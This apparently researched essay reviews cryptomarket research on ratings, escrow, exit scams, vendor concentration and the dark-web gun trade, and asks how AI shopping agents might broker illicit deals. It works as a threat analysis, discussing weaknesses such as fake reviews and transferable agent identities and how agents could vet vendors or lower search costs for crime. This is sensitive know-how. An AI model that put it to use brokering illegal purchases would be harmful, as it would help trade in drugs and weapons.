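# What cryptomarket research predicts about AI agents brokering illicit transactions

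## How cryptomarkets and AI shopping agents work

A cryptomarket is an anonymous online market where many vendors sell mostly illegal goods, chiefly drugs, usually for cryptocurrency. Buyers and vendors use pseudonyms and reach the site through Tor, a browser that hides their location, so neither side can sue the other or complain to the police when a deal goes wrong. Cryptomarkets have nonetheless lasted for fifteen years. Criminologists, sociologists and computer scientists have studied them closely, partly because the sites leave a public trail of listings and reviews, which street dealing does not.

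Cryptomarket research now bears on AI because AI agents, programs built on language models that can take actions as well as answer questions, have begun to shop and bargain for their users. A brokering agent is one that finds, vets or bargains with trading partners on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. Illegal traders have always had trouble getting such help, and they face a high search cost, meaning the time, money and risk that go into finding a suitable trading partner. Direct evidence of agents brokering crime is thin, but cryptomarkets have already lowered that search cost once, and what followed is a reasonable, if indirect, guide to what might happen if agents lower it again.

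### One sale, from listing to dispute

A cryptomarket sale starts with a listing that resembles a page on eBay or Amazon, according to Haynie and Duxbury's (2024) review of the sociological research, *Online Illegal Cryptomarkets*. The listing describes the product and shows earlier buyers' comments and numerical ratings. The buyer compares vendors, picks one and pays in cryptocurrency.

The buyer's payment ordinarily goes into escrow, meaning that a third party holds it until the buyer confirms delivery or someone settles a dispute. The third party is usually the market's operator, who takes a commission. The vendor then sends the goods, generally by ordinary post. Once the buyer confirms that the parcel has arrived, the operator releases the money to the vendor and the buyer's rating joins the vendor's record. Haynie and Duxbury note, however, that in many markets the buyer must enter a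 rating to complete the transaction and may be able to revise it after the product arrives. Some buyers may therefore have entered the ratings on record before they opened their parcels.

If the parcel never arrives or contains the wrong item, the buyer can open a dispute. Market staff read the messages, check both parties' histories, and award the money to one side or split it. Because they cannot inspect the goods, they can hardly tell a vendor who sent nothing from a buyer who falsely claims that nothing arrived. This is one reason past records matter so much.

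Some sales skip the protection. In early release, the buyer lets the vendor have the payment before the goods arrive. Vendors like it because escrow ties up their cash and leaves it in the operator's hands while the price of the cryptocurrency moves. For the buyer it removes the main safeguard against fraud, and it opens the way to the exit scam: a vendor or market operator takes the money entrusted to them and disappears. A vendor can do this by collecting early payments on orders that will never ship. An operator can do it on a far larger scale, by closing the site with everyone's escrow inside. Escrow therefore protects buyers from vendors at the price of exposing both to the operator. (How well ratings and escrow restrain cheating in practice is an empirical matter, with a literature of its own.)

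### From Silk Road to the present

Silk Road, which opened in 2011, was the first cryptomarket to combine these pieces at scale, and it had a near-monopoly until the FBI seized it in October 2013. In *Cryptomarkets*, a 2019 research handbook, Martin, Cunliffe and Munksgaard describe a period of hacks, scams and chaos among its successors, followed by a state of flux that looked permanent after Operation Onymous, an international police crackdown in 2014. That flux has continued. AlphaBay grew larger than Silk Road had ever been before police closed it in 2017. Hydra, a Russian-language market, outgrew AlphaBay before German police seized its servers in 2022, and police shut down Archetyp, a large European drug market, in 2025. Other markets closed because their operators ran off with the money or retired. Individual markets tend to be short-lived, but vendors and buyers have so far kept finding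 new ones.

### How large the trade is

The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) provides the most recent figure. Its *What is the dark web?* cites "one estimate" that darknet markets (another name for cryptomarkets) had sales of about US$2.5 billion in 2025, mostly of drugs. UNODC equates this to about 1.6 per cent of all crime-related sales on the dark web and 0.01 per cent of all cryptocurrency transactions recorded on blockchains. Sanctions evasion was the most valuable illegal activity on the dark web that year.

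Haynie and Duxbury, by contrast, describe cryptomarkets in their abstract as "constituting about 10% of all drug trades". The two statements cannot both be true of the same quantity. If $2.5 billion were a tenth of the world's drug trade by value, the whole trade would be worth $25 billion a year, but UNODC valued world retail drug sales at roughly $320 billion in 2003. The cryptomarket share of that older total is below one per cent.

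The gap could come from differences in scope or in what is counted. In the body of the review, the claim is about "online drug markets", which can include social media and messaging apps as well as cryptomarkets, and its source is a 2021 UNODC report. A share of trades differs from a share of money, because a purchase of a few pills and a wholesale deal each count as one trade. The review also reports that 11.3 per cent of respondents to the Global Drug Survey, a web questionnaire that people choose to answer, had bought drugs on cryptomarkets. This is a share of people, so someone who bought once counts as much as a weekly customer.

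The UNODC figure is probably too low. It appears to rest on blockchain tracing, which only picks up payments to addresses that analysts have linked to a market and misses most payments in currencies designed to resist tracing. But the true total would have to be more than ten times higher to reach a tenth of the drug trade by value, and nothing in either source supports an error of that size. The $2.5 billion is still the better number to use, and it makes cryptomarkets a large business but a small part of the drug trade.

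### What consumer agents can do

Agentic commerce is buying and selling in which AI agents carry out some or all of the steps. It reached a wide public in the second half of 2026. On 8 September, Meta launched Muse, a personal agent for adults in the United States. Meta said Muse can "open a browser, fill out forms, and negotiate on their behalf", Ortutay (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*. Muse can also choose a product and check out, but most consumers do not trust AI enough to let it spend their money, according to *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (Sataua, 2026).

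OpenAI's rival agents, called Dots, work on standing assignments. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, from 2 December 2026, gives the example of a television whose price drops $300 a few weeks after the user buys it. The agent detects the drop, checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request. In another example, the agent watches several websites for flats that fit a budget. These small errands involve searching, reading a counterparty's terms and pressing a claim, which make up much of a broker's work.

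Payment is more tightly controlled. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI released in November, gives the agent a substitute token so that it never handles the real card details. In *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), OpenAI promises a security check on every purchase. Steele (2026) explains in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves with a face or fingerprint scan. Steele adds that OpenAI eventually wants agents to have more control, and that some retailers ban them. By early December, American Plus and Pro subscribers could use the wallet, according to Keverenge (2026) in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*.

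This arrangement would suit an illicit buyer poorly because it ties each purchase to a bank card and a person's approval, and it runs through a company that can refuse the request. Other agents have fewer of these constraints. In *SoK*, a survey of security in agentic commerce, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) rank agents on four levels, from advisers that only recommend to fully autonomous agents that handle money without human approval of each transaction. They place OpenClaw, an open-source framework in which the language model can itself control a cryptocurrency wallet, at the autonomous end. A Dot that must ask before each payment is far less autonomous.

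Unreliability also limits AI agents. In *ShellBench*, Ewington-Pitsos (2026) gave agents 100 everyday tasks in realistic workspaces with messy files and conflicting data, and graded 53,100 attempts for correctness and safety. The best of the twelve models, GPT-6 Astra, had a pass rate of 62.5 per cent. The tasks were general errands, so this result is weak evidence about shopping in particular, and OpenAI has since released a newer model. Still, a broker that fails more than a third of its errands needs supervision, which is part of the work it is supposed to save.

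### Three protocols for trade between strangers

Card networks and app companies vouch for the parties in consumer shopping. Developers have also built open protocols for agents dealing with parties that nobody vouches for, and these closely resemble the systems that cryptomarkets use. The protocols are lawful and have lawful uses.

x402 handles payment. It takes its name from the web's status code 402, "Payment Required". An agent asks a server for something, say a data feed; the server replies with the code and machine-readable payment instructions; the agent pays and repeats the request. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, launched the protocol in May 2025. In July 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that a new body with 40 members, among them Visa, Mastercard and Google, had taken it over, with support for payments from ordinary cards to stablecoins (cryptocurrencies that track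 the value of a currency such as the dollar).

ERC-8004, a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, handles agents' identity and reputation. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed it in *ERC-8004* in August 2025. It has three public registries: one gives each agent an identifier, one stores clients' feedback, with scores from 0 to 100, and one records independent checks of an agent's work. A later version, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, acknowledges that fake-identity attacks, in which one party runs many accounts to manipulate ratings, remain possible. That version also lets an owner transfer an agent's identifier, so the new owner could presumably take over a good record. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, note that the registry gives an agent a protocol identity, which is a persistent label on the blockchain, but not an economic identity, which is a person or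 firm that can be held responsible for what the agent does.

*ERC-8183*, a draft by Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), describes an escrow system in which a client locks payment for a job in a blockchain contract, a provider submits the work, and an evaluator decides whether to pay the provider or refund the client. If the deadline passes without a decision, the client can reclaim the payment. Because the contract holds the funds, no market operator has a pool of them to steal. The weak point becomes the evaluator. The client may fill that role, in which case the provider has to trust the client to judge the work fairly after receiving it.

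When Mao and colleagues surveyed the field in early 2026, the two Ethereum drafts were still in limited use, and x402 had early adopters. By an unaudited count, agents on one platform, Virtuals, had paid each other over $3 million without escrow, which is less than cryptomarkets turn over in a day.

### Six steps of brokerage, and what carries over

Brokering a trade between strangers takes six steps. Cryptomarkets and agents divide the labour differently at each of them.

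| Step | On a cryptomarket | What an agent could take over |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | The buyer browses listings and forums | Searching many sites at once, continuously |
| Vetting | The buyer reads ratings and comments | Reading whole records and comparing them |
| Bargaining | Vendors post prices; some haggle by message | Negotiating with many vendors in parallel |
| Paying | The buyer pays into the operator's escrow | Sending payment, or locking it in a contract |
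| Delivering | The post carries a parcel | Digital goods only; a parcel still needs people |
| Settling disputes | Market staff decide | Filing claims, or judging them as evaluator |

The table suggests that a cryptomarket finding applies to AI agents only if it depends on a difficulty or risk of trading that agents also change. Haynie and Duxbury's review reports that prices tend to be more uniform on cryptomarkets than offline, because vendors compete worldwide for buyers who can compare them. Agents also make sellers easier to compare, so prices should become more uniform where agents do the shopping. The review also reports an argument that cryptomarkets reduce violence because buyers and sellers never meet. That benefit does not carry over when an agent arranges a handover in a car park, because the buyer and seller still meet.

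The rule does not determine the direction or size of the change. An agent can write false reviews as easily as it reads honest ones, so vetting could end up taking more effort than before. The size is unclear because cryptomarkets changed several things together (anonymity, ratings, escrow, postal delivery), and comparing a cryptomarket with a street corner cannot show how much each contributed. Haynie and Duxbury report that drugs generally cost more online than off, which suggests that buyers get more than easier search. Comparisons within a single market are better evidence here, because the vendors differ in their ratings and little else.

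A cryptomarket buyer already has a search page, a review history and an escrow service, so an agent can make buying only modestly easier. Much illicit trade happens in messaging channels and invitation-only groups, where a newcomer may have none of these. If brokering agents do make illicit trade easier, the effect may well be larger in those channels and groups, which researchers have found much harder to observe.

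## What sales records show about reputation and escrow

Nearly everything researchers know about trust on cryptomarkets comes from copies of the markets' own web pages. A brokering agent would have to vet vendors using much the same pages, so it would also miss whatever they leave out.

### Copying a market

Researchers copy a market by running a program that requests every listing and vendor page through Tor and saves each one. A second program then extracts the products, prices, ratings and comments. Christin (2012), in *Traveling the Silk Road*, copied the original Silk Road this way over eight months, daily for nearly six of them, and recorded more than 24,400 separate items for sale. Frequent copying matters because vendors take listings down, and a listing that is posted and removed between two visits will be missing from the data, along with its reviews.

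Silk Road did not publish its orders, so Christin used feedback counts as a stand-in for sales. Multiplying each piece of feedback by the listed price gives an estimate of revenue. The estimate can be too low because some orders get no feedback and an order for ten units may get only one review. It can also be too high, since it includes fake sales in which a vendor buys from himself through a second account. *Trust in Cryptomarkets for Illicit Drugs* (Moeller, 2023) describes dishonest sellers who use false accounts and fake positive feedback to pass for reliable ones. A fake sale costs the vendor only the market's commission, because the rest of the price comes back to him.

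These errors may partly cancel out in an estimate of a whole market's size. They are a worse problem for someone judging a single vendor, because the vendors with the most to hide have the most reason to buy fake reviews.

Some markets displayed more information than Silk Road did. *The Risk Creates the Reward* (Holtkamp, Duxbury and Haynie, 2025) uses data from Silk Road 3.1, a later market under the same name, which displayed each vendor's transaction history with the buyer's pseudonym, the price paid, the rating and any comment. The data include 10,465 drug sales between 82 vendors and 4,809 buyers, from January 2017 to February 2018. The pseudonyms are especially useful because they let a researcher distinguish a buyer's first purchase from later ones. The records cover only completed sales, so they don't show how many people looked at a vendor and didn't buy.

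### Nearly everyone gets five stars

Christin collected 184,804 pieces of feedback, of which 97.8 per cent were positive (four or five out of five) and about 1 per cent gave the lowest score. Ratings on later markets were also mostly positive. On Silk Road 3.1, 90.7 per cent of transactions had a perfect rating. In *Trust intermediary in a cryptomarket for illegal drugs*, Andrei, Barrera and colleagues (2023) found that AlphaBay vendors averaged about 46 positive reviews and 0.5 negative ones.

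Several things could produce scores like these. Most parcels may arrive. Vendors who cheat may leave or return under a new name, so the pages mostly show vendors who have lasted. Unhappy buyers may also keep quiet because, as Holtkamp and colleagues point out, a vendor can punish a bad review by refusing to refund or resend the order. Any mix of these could produce the 97.8 per cent figure, so it can't be read as the share of orders that went well.

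A clean record gives a buyer some evidence of how often a vendor's orders go wrong. Suppose a vendor has 50 ratings, all good. If one order in ten went wrong, a run like that would happen only about once in 200 tries, so a buyer can fairly safely rule out a failure rate that high. If one order in fifty went wrong, the same run would happen more than a third of the time. As a rule of thumb, after *n* good ratings and no bad ones, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*, which is 6 per cent after 50 ratings and 0.3 per cent after 1,000.

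This calculation holds only if the ratings are honest, unhappy buyers are as likely to leave ratings as happy ones, and the vendor keeps behaving as before. All three assumptions are doubtful on a cryptomarket.

*The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets* (Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) argues that seller reputations on legal platforms are also biased. It proposes a measure called "effective percent positive", which divides a seller's positive ratings by all of the seller's transactions, so unrated transactions lower the score. Holtkamp and colleagues use a measure of the same name but describe it as the share of positive reviews among all reviews, which ignores unrated transactions. Buyers can calculate the original measure only where the market displays a count of the seller's orders.

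An exit scam breaks the assumption that vendors stay the same. Christin describes a suspected case on Silk Road in which a vendor built a good reputation, then turned to fraud and left. A vendor planning this behaves like an honest one until the last few weeks, and may behave better, since a good record brings in more orders and so more money to steal.

Reviews are also limited to what buyers can observe. A buyer knows whether the parcel came, how long it took and whether the packaging was discreet, but can hardly judge purity without a laboratory. When Holtkamp and colleagues scored the tone of comments, they had to add "received" to their dictionary of positive words because buyers mentioned arrival so often. A vendor who delivers adulterated drugs promptly could keep getting good reviews for a long time.

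### What a good record earns

Reputation can keep anonymous vendors honest only if it brings them higher prices or more customers later, enough to make up for what they could gain by cheating. That gain is the price of one order, or of a few dozen in an exit scam.

*Order without Law* (Przepiorka, Norbutas and Corten, 2017) uses transaction data from a cryptomarket for illegal drugs to relate buyers' ratings of finished deals to the vendor's later prices and speed of sale. Vendors with better rating histories charged more and sold faster than vendors with a bad history or none. This matters because theories of trade had often assumed that strangers need courts, or at least social ties, to cooperate on this scale.

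Taylor (2026), in *Rain Drop, Drop Top, Putting These Pounds in Your Mailbox*, finds something similar in 43,208 AlphaBay listings, which include fraud products, counterfeits and weapons as well as drugs. Better ratings were associated with higher prices for nearly every type of product, and favourable comments were associated with higher prices for fewer types. The size of the premium varied by product. However, these regressions compare different vendors, and a vendor with better goods may both get better ratings and charge more, so buyers might be paying for the quality of the goods rather than the vendor's reputation.

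Holtkamp and colleagues deal with this problem by comparing each vendor with himself over time. They hold constant the vendor's fixed characteristics, the month, the type of drug and the weight of the order, and test whether buyers pay more after a month in which the vendor's record was better. On average, buyers do not pay more. A one-point rise in the share of five-star ratings changes the price by an estimated minus 0.1 per cent, with a standard error as large as the estimate. The effect of favourable comments is also indistinguishable from zero.

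The link between reputation and price depends on the kind of drug. For non-prescription drugs such as heroin and cocaine, the model's coefficients imply that prices are roughly 7 per cent higher when the share of five-star ratings rises by ten percentage points, and about 9 per cent higher for the same rise in favourable comments. For prescription drugs, prices barely rise with a better record. When a vendor's share of five-star ratings was ten points below average, the model predicts that a non-prescription order would fetch $108 and a prescription one $177. Holtkamp and colleagues argue that buyers can check the quality of a factory-made tablet by comparing its markings in a photograph with a reference picture, but have to rely on the vendor for powder, which has no markings.

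I find that explanation plausible, with reservations.

Only about a tenth of the sales involved prescription drugs. The result for star ratings barely meets the usual threshold for statistical significance, though the result for comments meets it easily. Haynie and Duxbury also warn that counterfeit pharmaceuticals circulate on these markets, so buyers may trust a familiar tablet more than they should. The prices reflect what buyers believed about quality, which may differ from the quality they got.

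Holtkamp and colleagues had also expected reputation to matter more for drugs that carry heavier penalties. They found no coherent pattern, either using the international drug schedules or in a much smaller set of 551 sales within the United States. A vendor's good record may reassure buyers about the product but not about the risk of arrest.

Results in this literature are often mixed. Jiao, Przepiorka and Buskens (2021) pooled studies of online markets, most of them legal, and found that a good reputation raises prices overall. But about 41 per cent of the studies found no effect or a negative one, according to Holtkamp and colleagues' summary, and 44 per cent found that a bad reputation had no effect on prices or raised them. These counts exaggerate the disagreement, because a small study can easily miss a real effect. Still, Jiao and colleagues report more variation than sampling error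 can explain, so the value of a good reputation seems to differ between settings.

Ratings may be useful even when the best-rated sellers can't charge more. In the doctoral thesis *Reputation effects in peer-to-peer online markets* (2023), Jiao argues that a rating system may work by attracting and keeping reliable sellers. If most of the remaining sellers are reliable, buyers have little reason to pay extra for the best-rated one. A zero premium could therefore mean that buyers ignore the ratings or that the ratings have already kept most unreliable sellers out. Prices from a single market can hardly distinguish these two explanations, because the sellers whom bad ratings drove out are no longer there to compare.

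### First purchases and repeat trade

A buyer who has already dealt with a vendor has better evidence than the vendor's star rating. In *Believe it when you see it*, Norbutas, Ruiter and Corten (2020) study what buyers do when a vendor they have trusted many times gets bad ratings from others. Holtkamp and colleagues conclude from this and related work that reputation matters most for attracting first-time buyers, and that its effect disappears once buyer and vendor have an established relationship.

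This makes sense because a newcomer has only other people's ratings to rely on. After five good deliveries, a buyer knows how the vendor treats them, from a record that fake accounts can't have produced. Selection may also explain part of the pattern. Buyers whose first order went badly tend not to place a second, so the pairs that keep trading are those in which trust was justified.

Repeat trade made up 57 per cent of sales on Silk Road 3.1. Andrei and colleagues estimated it at between 15 and 34 per cent on AlphaBay, but they had to infer it from the wording of comments, which is a much rougher method than following a buyer's pseudonym. Returning buyers on Silk Road 3.1 paid about the same as new ones, so vendors do not seem to have charged them more or given them a discount.

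Trust in a known partner, trust in a score and trust in the market operator are distinct. Trust in a partner comes from a buyer's own deals, so it takes time to build and is of little use to anyone else. A score lets a newcomer rely on other buyers' experience, but the vendor may have posted some of the reviews. A vendor's record is no guide to the risk of an exit scam by the operator.

The operator has some reason to police vendors. Nosko and Tadelis argue that buyers may judge a whole platform by a single transaction, so one bad seller loses the others business. Holtkamp and colleagues cite work suggesting that in illegal markets, higher general trust in a market goes with higher prices and more frequent purchases. But the operator has this motive only as long as it earns more from running the market than from taking the money the market holds.

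### Escrow and its odd effect on sales

Escrow should help most where people trust each other least. Andrei and colleagues tested this on AlphaBay with 466,714 transactions from 30,459 listings, posted by 2,566 vendors between March 2015 and January 2017. Vendors chose the payment method for each listing. Buyers could not change it, but they could often choose between similar listings, sometimes from the same vendor. About 80 per cent of listings used escrow and the rest required early release.

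The study compares listings by the same vendor at about the same time, controlling for the drug, its origin, the quantity and the price. Andrei and colleagues report that escrow listings sold 5.4 fewer items each, against an average of about 15. But the coefficient in their model implies a fall of roughly 22 per cent, or about three or four items on an average listing, so the direction of the difference is more certain than its size.

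Reputation and escrow appear to substitute for each other. By the model's estimates, doubling a vendor's positive reviews is associated with about 5 per cent more sales on early-release listings and almost no change on escrow listings. This is consistent with buyers checking reviews mainly when nothing else protects them.

For orders above about $1,100, however, escrow was associated with more sales. A vendor has little reason to risk a good reputation to steal $50, but may decide that $5,000 is worth it, especially when the only other penalty is losing a $300 deposit with the market. High-value deals were a small share of transactions but brought in $108 million, or 44 per cent of revenue. Escrow therefore seems to matter for much of the revenue, even though it does little for the typical sale.

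Andrei and colleagues favor the explanation that escrow reduces sales by crowding out trust, meaning that a formal guarantee weakens the goodwill between traders. Their evidence is that comments after early-release deals were warmer and used words like "trust" slightly more often. Higher prices seem less likely to explain the lower sales, because the price difference between escrow and early-release listings shrank to an insignificant 34 cents per gram once the model accounted for what was on sale.

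That evidence is weak. Buyers are more willing to pay early when they already trust the vendor, so their comments would be warmer regardless of how escrow affects goodwill. Some early-release buyers may also have rated parcels before they arrived, which could have affected the comments. The sales result has a similar weakness. Vendors decide which listings get escrow, and if they require early payment mainly for listings that already sell well, escrow listings will sell less even if escrow deters no one.

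As expected, returning customers also make vendors less likely to offer escrow, but the effect is tiny. An additional 305 transactions from returning customers lower the chance of escrow by one percentage point.

### Guarantors on a cybercrime forum

Forums lack the built-in checkout of a cryptomarket, and on some of them holding the money has become a separate role. In *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service*, Jeannot, Marion and colleagues (2026) studied this role on Exploit, a large Russian-language cybercrime forum, in the trade in crypters, which disguise malware so that antivirus software misses it. They used a language model to extract the details of 491 threads, containing 2,949 posts from January 2020 to August 2025, and people checked the results.

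Forum members expect deals to go through a guarantor, who holds the payment and rules on disputes. Moderators close the threads of vendors who break the rules and require a deposit to reopen them. (The paper gives the deposit as $500 to $1,500 in one place and $1,000 to $1,800 in another.) Members also vote each other's reputation up or down, and buyers openly scold vendors who try to avoid the guarantor. Newcomers usually start by offering a low price or free work in exchange for a review.

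A deposit gives a vendor with no history something to lose, which a reputation score cannot do. A $1,000 deposit strongly deters cheating on a $50 job, but only weakly when a buyer is paying up to $20,000 for source code. For larger deals, the buyer needs the guarantor to hold the whole payment, which brings back the problem of trusting whoever holds the money.

Fraud is common even with these safeguards. Experienced members estimate that most crypter sellers on the forum are scammers or do substandard work. This is only their impression, but it contrasts sharply with the near-perfect scores on cryptomarkets. Jeannot and colleagues find that buyers with a one-off need are the most exposed to fraud, because they have no long-standing supplier to go back to.

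Jeannot and colleagues argue that without guarantors and deposits the market would remain fragmented and open to exit scams. They may be right, but they could not test this, because they read posts without being able to verify which deals took place and had no comparable group of deals without a guarantor. The fraud may be concentrated among buyers who skipped the guarantor, in which case the system works for those who use it. It may also happen in deals that used one, because a guarantor who can confirm that a file arrived may still struggle to tell whether it was as good as promised. Members argue disputes publicly on the forum, so others can see how a guarantor rules, but it is much harder for an outsider to know whether the rulings are correct.

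### What an agent could add to vetting

An agent could most clearly improve on human buyers by reading the comments they skip. Silk Road 3.1 displayed a vendor's overall score prominently but only six comments per page, so buyers had to click through several pages to read older ones. For this reason, Holtkamp and colleagues counted only the previous month's comments. Comments also carry different information from star ratings. The two measures were slightly negatively correlated on that market, and comments were more reliably linked to prices for drugs of uncertain quality. An agent could read a vendor's whole history in seconds and notice, for example, that complaints about late parcels had become more frequent.

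About 70 per cent of sales on Silk Road 3.1 had no comment, which limits how much there is to read. Reading more reviews reduces the uncertainty that comes from a small sample, but it does not account for unhappy buyers who stayed silent. Even thousands of reviews cannot establish a drug's purity if the buyers could not judge it and nobody tested it. Reviews also cannot show whether a vendor or the market's operator plans to disappear soon.

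Ratings can be very informative under better conditions than a cryptomarket's. *When and Why Do Buyers Rate in Online Markets*, a study of eBay, estimates that after 25 transactions the chance of correctly identifying a seller's type exceeds 95 per cent. But eBay's sellers trade under the law, and the estimate depends on a model of how eBay's buyers learn and rate. There is little reason to expect the same accuracy from 25 reviews on a cryptomarket, where a seller has more freedom to fake a record or abandon it.

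An agent could do better by getting information that is not in the reviews. With digital goods, it can sometimes inspect a sample before paying, as buyers on Exploit already do. A service that acted for many principals could also keep records of how its own deals turned out. When it placed a new customer's first order, it might already have bought from that vendor many times and would know that those sales were real. This is speculation, as none of these studies observed such a service, but the service would give first-time buyers the benefits of repeat trade. These buyers now depend most on ratings, and on Exploit fraud hits occasional buyers hardest.

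Agents could also weaken trust in illicit trade. An agent told to find the best offer for every order may keep moving its principal to new vendors, and with each move the principal relies on a reputation score instead of direct experience. The effect on trust may therefore depend on whether agents go back to vendors who delivered last time.

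## What drug and weapons studies show about search, matching and delivery

Buyers who return to a vendor they trust don't need to search, so repeat trade limits how useful an agent's searching could be. More than half of sales on Silk Road 3.1 were repeat trade, so an agent's searching could have helped mainly with the other sales and with people who never bought because they could not find a seller.

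Offline, buyers often need an introduction to find a seller. Arms dealers normally expect one, or some other vetting, before dealing with a stranger, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' summary of RAND Europe's research on dark-web guns (UNODA, 2018). Cryptomarkets removed that requirement and, as Giommoni (2023) notes, also let drug dealers expand by selling to strangers.

Drugs and guns appeared on the same sites, with the same search pages, ratings and escrow. These sites made both easier to find, but only the drug trade grew large. Comparing the two helps show when easier search is enough to make a trade grow.

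### Buyers, vendors and prices in the drug trade

In surveys reviewed by Haynie and Duxbury, people who buy drugs online report buying more often, trying a wider range of drugs and using them in more harmful ways. They value the convenience and feel safer than on the street, and some find substances they cannot get offline. These findings could mean that the difficulty of finding a seller had been limiting purchases, or that the heaviest and most curious users were the first to try cryptomarkets. Surveys of people who already buy online can hardly distinguish between these explanations.

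Online buyers also report placing one large order to last a long time. That makes sense if every order has drawbacks that don't depend on its size, such as the wait and the risk that customs will open the parcel. Easier search does not reduce those drawbacks.

A change in American drug law gives some evidence on how quickly buyers can find a new source. In 2014 the US Drug Enforcement Administration put hydrocodone, a prescription opioid, under tighter control. According to Haynie and Duxbury's summary, Martin and colleagues (2018) found that dark-web sales of hydrocodone rose for a while, and that sales of fentanyl and heroin rose over the longer term. Haynie and Duxbury attribute the longer-term rise to former hydrocodone users moving to cheaper and stronger opioids, though sales totals cannot confirm that the same people switched. These buyers already wanted a drug that is small and easy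 to post, so finding a seller may have been the main obstacle left.

Sales seem very unevenly divided among vendors. In *Remaining anonymous?*, Joyce and Jofre (2025) examined court files from 80 arrest cases, nearly all of them American. In the 38 files that gave a number of sales, vendors averaged 6,306 sales each, ranging from 50 to 78,000. The largest vendor therefore made about a third of all the sales in those files. Earnings were just as uneven, averaging about $2.1 million across 29 files, with a high of $19 million. Police may prefer to pursue big vendors, so these averages probably overstate what a typical vendor sells.

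Balakrishnan and Grinberg (2025), in *How Cybersecurity Behaviors affect the Success of Darknet Drug Vendors*, examined which factors are associated with being a large vendor. They analyzed 2014 and 2015 listings by 2,653 vendors on Agora, one of the largest markets of its time. The median vendor had 18 listings in two product categories, while the largest had 815 listings in 24 categories. In their full model, each additional category multiplied the odds of having more listings than the median vendor by 2.69 and the odds of being in the top tenth by 1.65. They conclude that successful vendors are diversified businesses rather than specialists.

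The link between diversification and scale is partly a result of how the study measures scale. It counts listings rather than sales, and a vendor needs at least one listing in each category. A vendor selling in 19 categories therefore has at least 19 listings, which is already above the median. The data also can't show whether diversifying helped vendors grow or came after they had grown.

Balakrishnan and Grinberg suggest that buyers discover vendors through a market's search function, which gives more visibility to vendors who list many kinds of product. An agent that read every listing on every site would make that visibility less valuable and might send more buyers to small specialists. But an agent that preferred vendors with long records would send even more trade to the largest ones. The net effect would depend on how agents rank vendors.

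Buyers also have few occasions to search. Those on Silk Road 3.1 made about 2.2 purchases each in 14 months, though some must have used other markets too. Market records also miss trade between buyers and sellers who start dealing with each other elsewhere. Childs, Coomber and colleagues (2020) explore this practice, which they call "direct dealing", in *Evolving and Diversifying Selling Practices on Drug Cryptomarkets*. Where it is common, market data will understate the share of repeat trade.

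Much of the drug trade on cryptomarkets stays within a country or region, even though a search page shows vendors from all over the world. Joyce and Jofre cite earlier studies in which vendors tended to ship within their own country, and Europeans traded more with each other than with people outside Europe. Only 17 of their own court files mentioned how far a vendor shipped. Ten of those vendors shipped only domestically, and seven also shipped abroad.

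In their news reports, by contrast, 259 of the 398 intercepted parcels with a known route had crossed a border. But customs officers check mail at borders, so parcels that cross one are more likely to be seized and reported in the news. The preference for domestic trade suggests that delivery matters more than search here, because a foreign listing is as easy to find as a domestic one, but the parcel has to get through customs.

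Prices also reflect risks other than arrest. Haynie and Duxbury describe mid-level dealers who accept thinner margins online to avoid getting involved with violent criminal organisations. Online buyers tend to be relatively well off and generally pay more than they would offline. Dealers can earn less while buyers pay more if commission, postage and lost parcels absorb the difference. People on both sides seem to give up money for safety. The risk of punishment is harder to detect in drug prices, since Holtkamp and colleagues found no coherent link between penalties and the value of a good reputation.

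### How small the gun trade is

Four studies counted weapons for sale on the dark web. RAND Europe, a policy research institute, and the University of Manchester copied listings from 12 cryptomarkets during one week in September 2016. Rhumorbarbe, Werner and colleagues (2017), in *Characterising the online weapons trafficking on cryptomarkets*, copied the weapons pages of nine markets by hand in February 2016. Copeland, Wallin and Holt (2020) examined single-vendor shops, where one vendor sells without a separate market operator. Broadhurst, Foye and colleagues (2021), in *Illicit firearms and other weapons on darknet markets*, followed both cryptomarkets and single-vendor shops for 22 weeks in 2019.

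| Study | Data from | Sites | Weapon-related listings | Firearms | Evidence of sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND Europe, in UNODA | September 2016 | 12 cryptomarkets | 811 of 167,693 (0.5%) | 339 | Feedback on about 45 firearm listings |
| Rhumorbarbe and colleagues | February 2016 | 9 cryptomarkets | 386 | 98 | Feedback on 6 firearm listings |
| Copeland, Wallin and Holt | February to May 2016 | 6 single-vendor shops | Firearms only | 105 | None |
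| Broadhurst and colleagues | July to December 2019 | 8 cryptomarkets, 12 single-vendor shops | 2,124 of 1,099,257 (0.2%) | 1,790 | Not measured |

The higher count in 2019 does not show that the trade grew, because Broadhurst and colleagues counted every listing that appeared over five months, whereas RAND Europe counted those on display in a single week. The lower share does not show a decline either, because the two studies covered different markets. In both, weapons were well under 1 per cent of listings.

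Most of the guns were handguns. Thomas Holt, one of Copeland's co-authors, was surprised by how few were military-grade, MSUToday reported. He also found that prices were not drastically different from those of legal guns, and asked why anyone would buy on the dark web instead.

Listings are a poor guide to trade, so RAND Europe estimated sales from feedback. For a listing with *n* pieces of feedback, the oldest *d* days old, it estimated monthly sales at 30*n*/*d*. Across the 12 markets, this gave 56 firearm sales a month, worth $74,733. Ammunition, explosives, parts and digital guides brought the total to about 136 sales and $80,000. UNODA compares the $80,000 with an earlier RAND estimate of $14.2 million a month for drugs, which is nearly 180 times as much.

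The formula can produce large numbers from very little evidence. A listing whose only feedback is three days old counts as ten sales a month, even if it never sells anything again. A single British listing accounted for six of the 56 estimated firearm sales. Fake and missing feedback distort the estimate, as they do for drugs, and the estimate excludes single-vendor shops. The true figure could be well above or below 56, but only an enormous error would bring firearm sales close to drug sales.

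Most gun listings had no sign of a sale. In RAND Europe's data, only about one in seven had any feedback, or one in six excluding replicas, none of which had sold. Rhumorbarbe and colleagues found feedback on only six of 98 firearm listings and ten of 386 weapon-related listings overall. But they also found 39 listings for custom firearm orders, so some buyers and vendors may have been negotiating in private.

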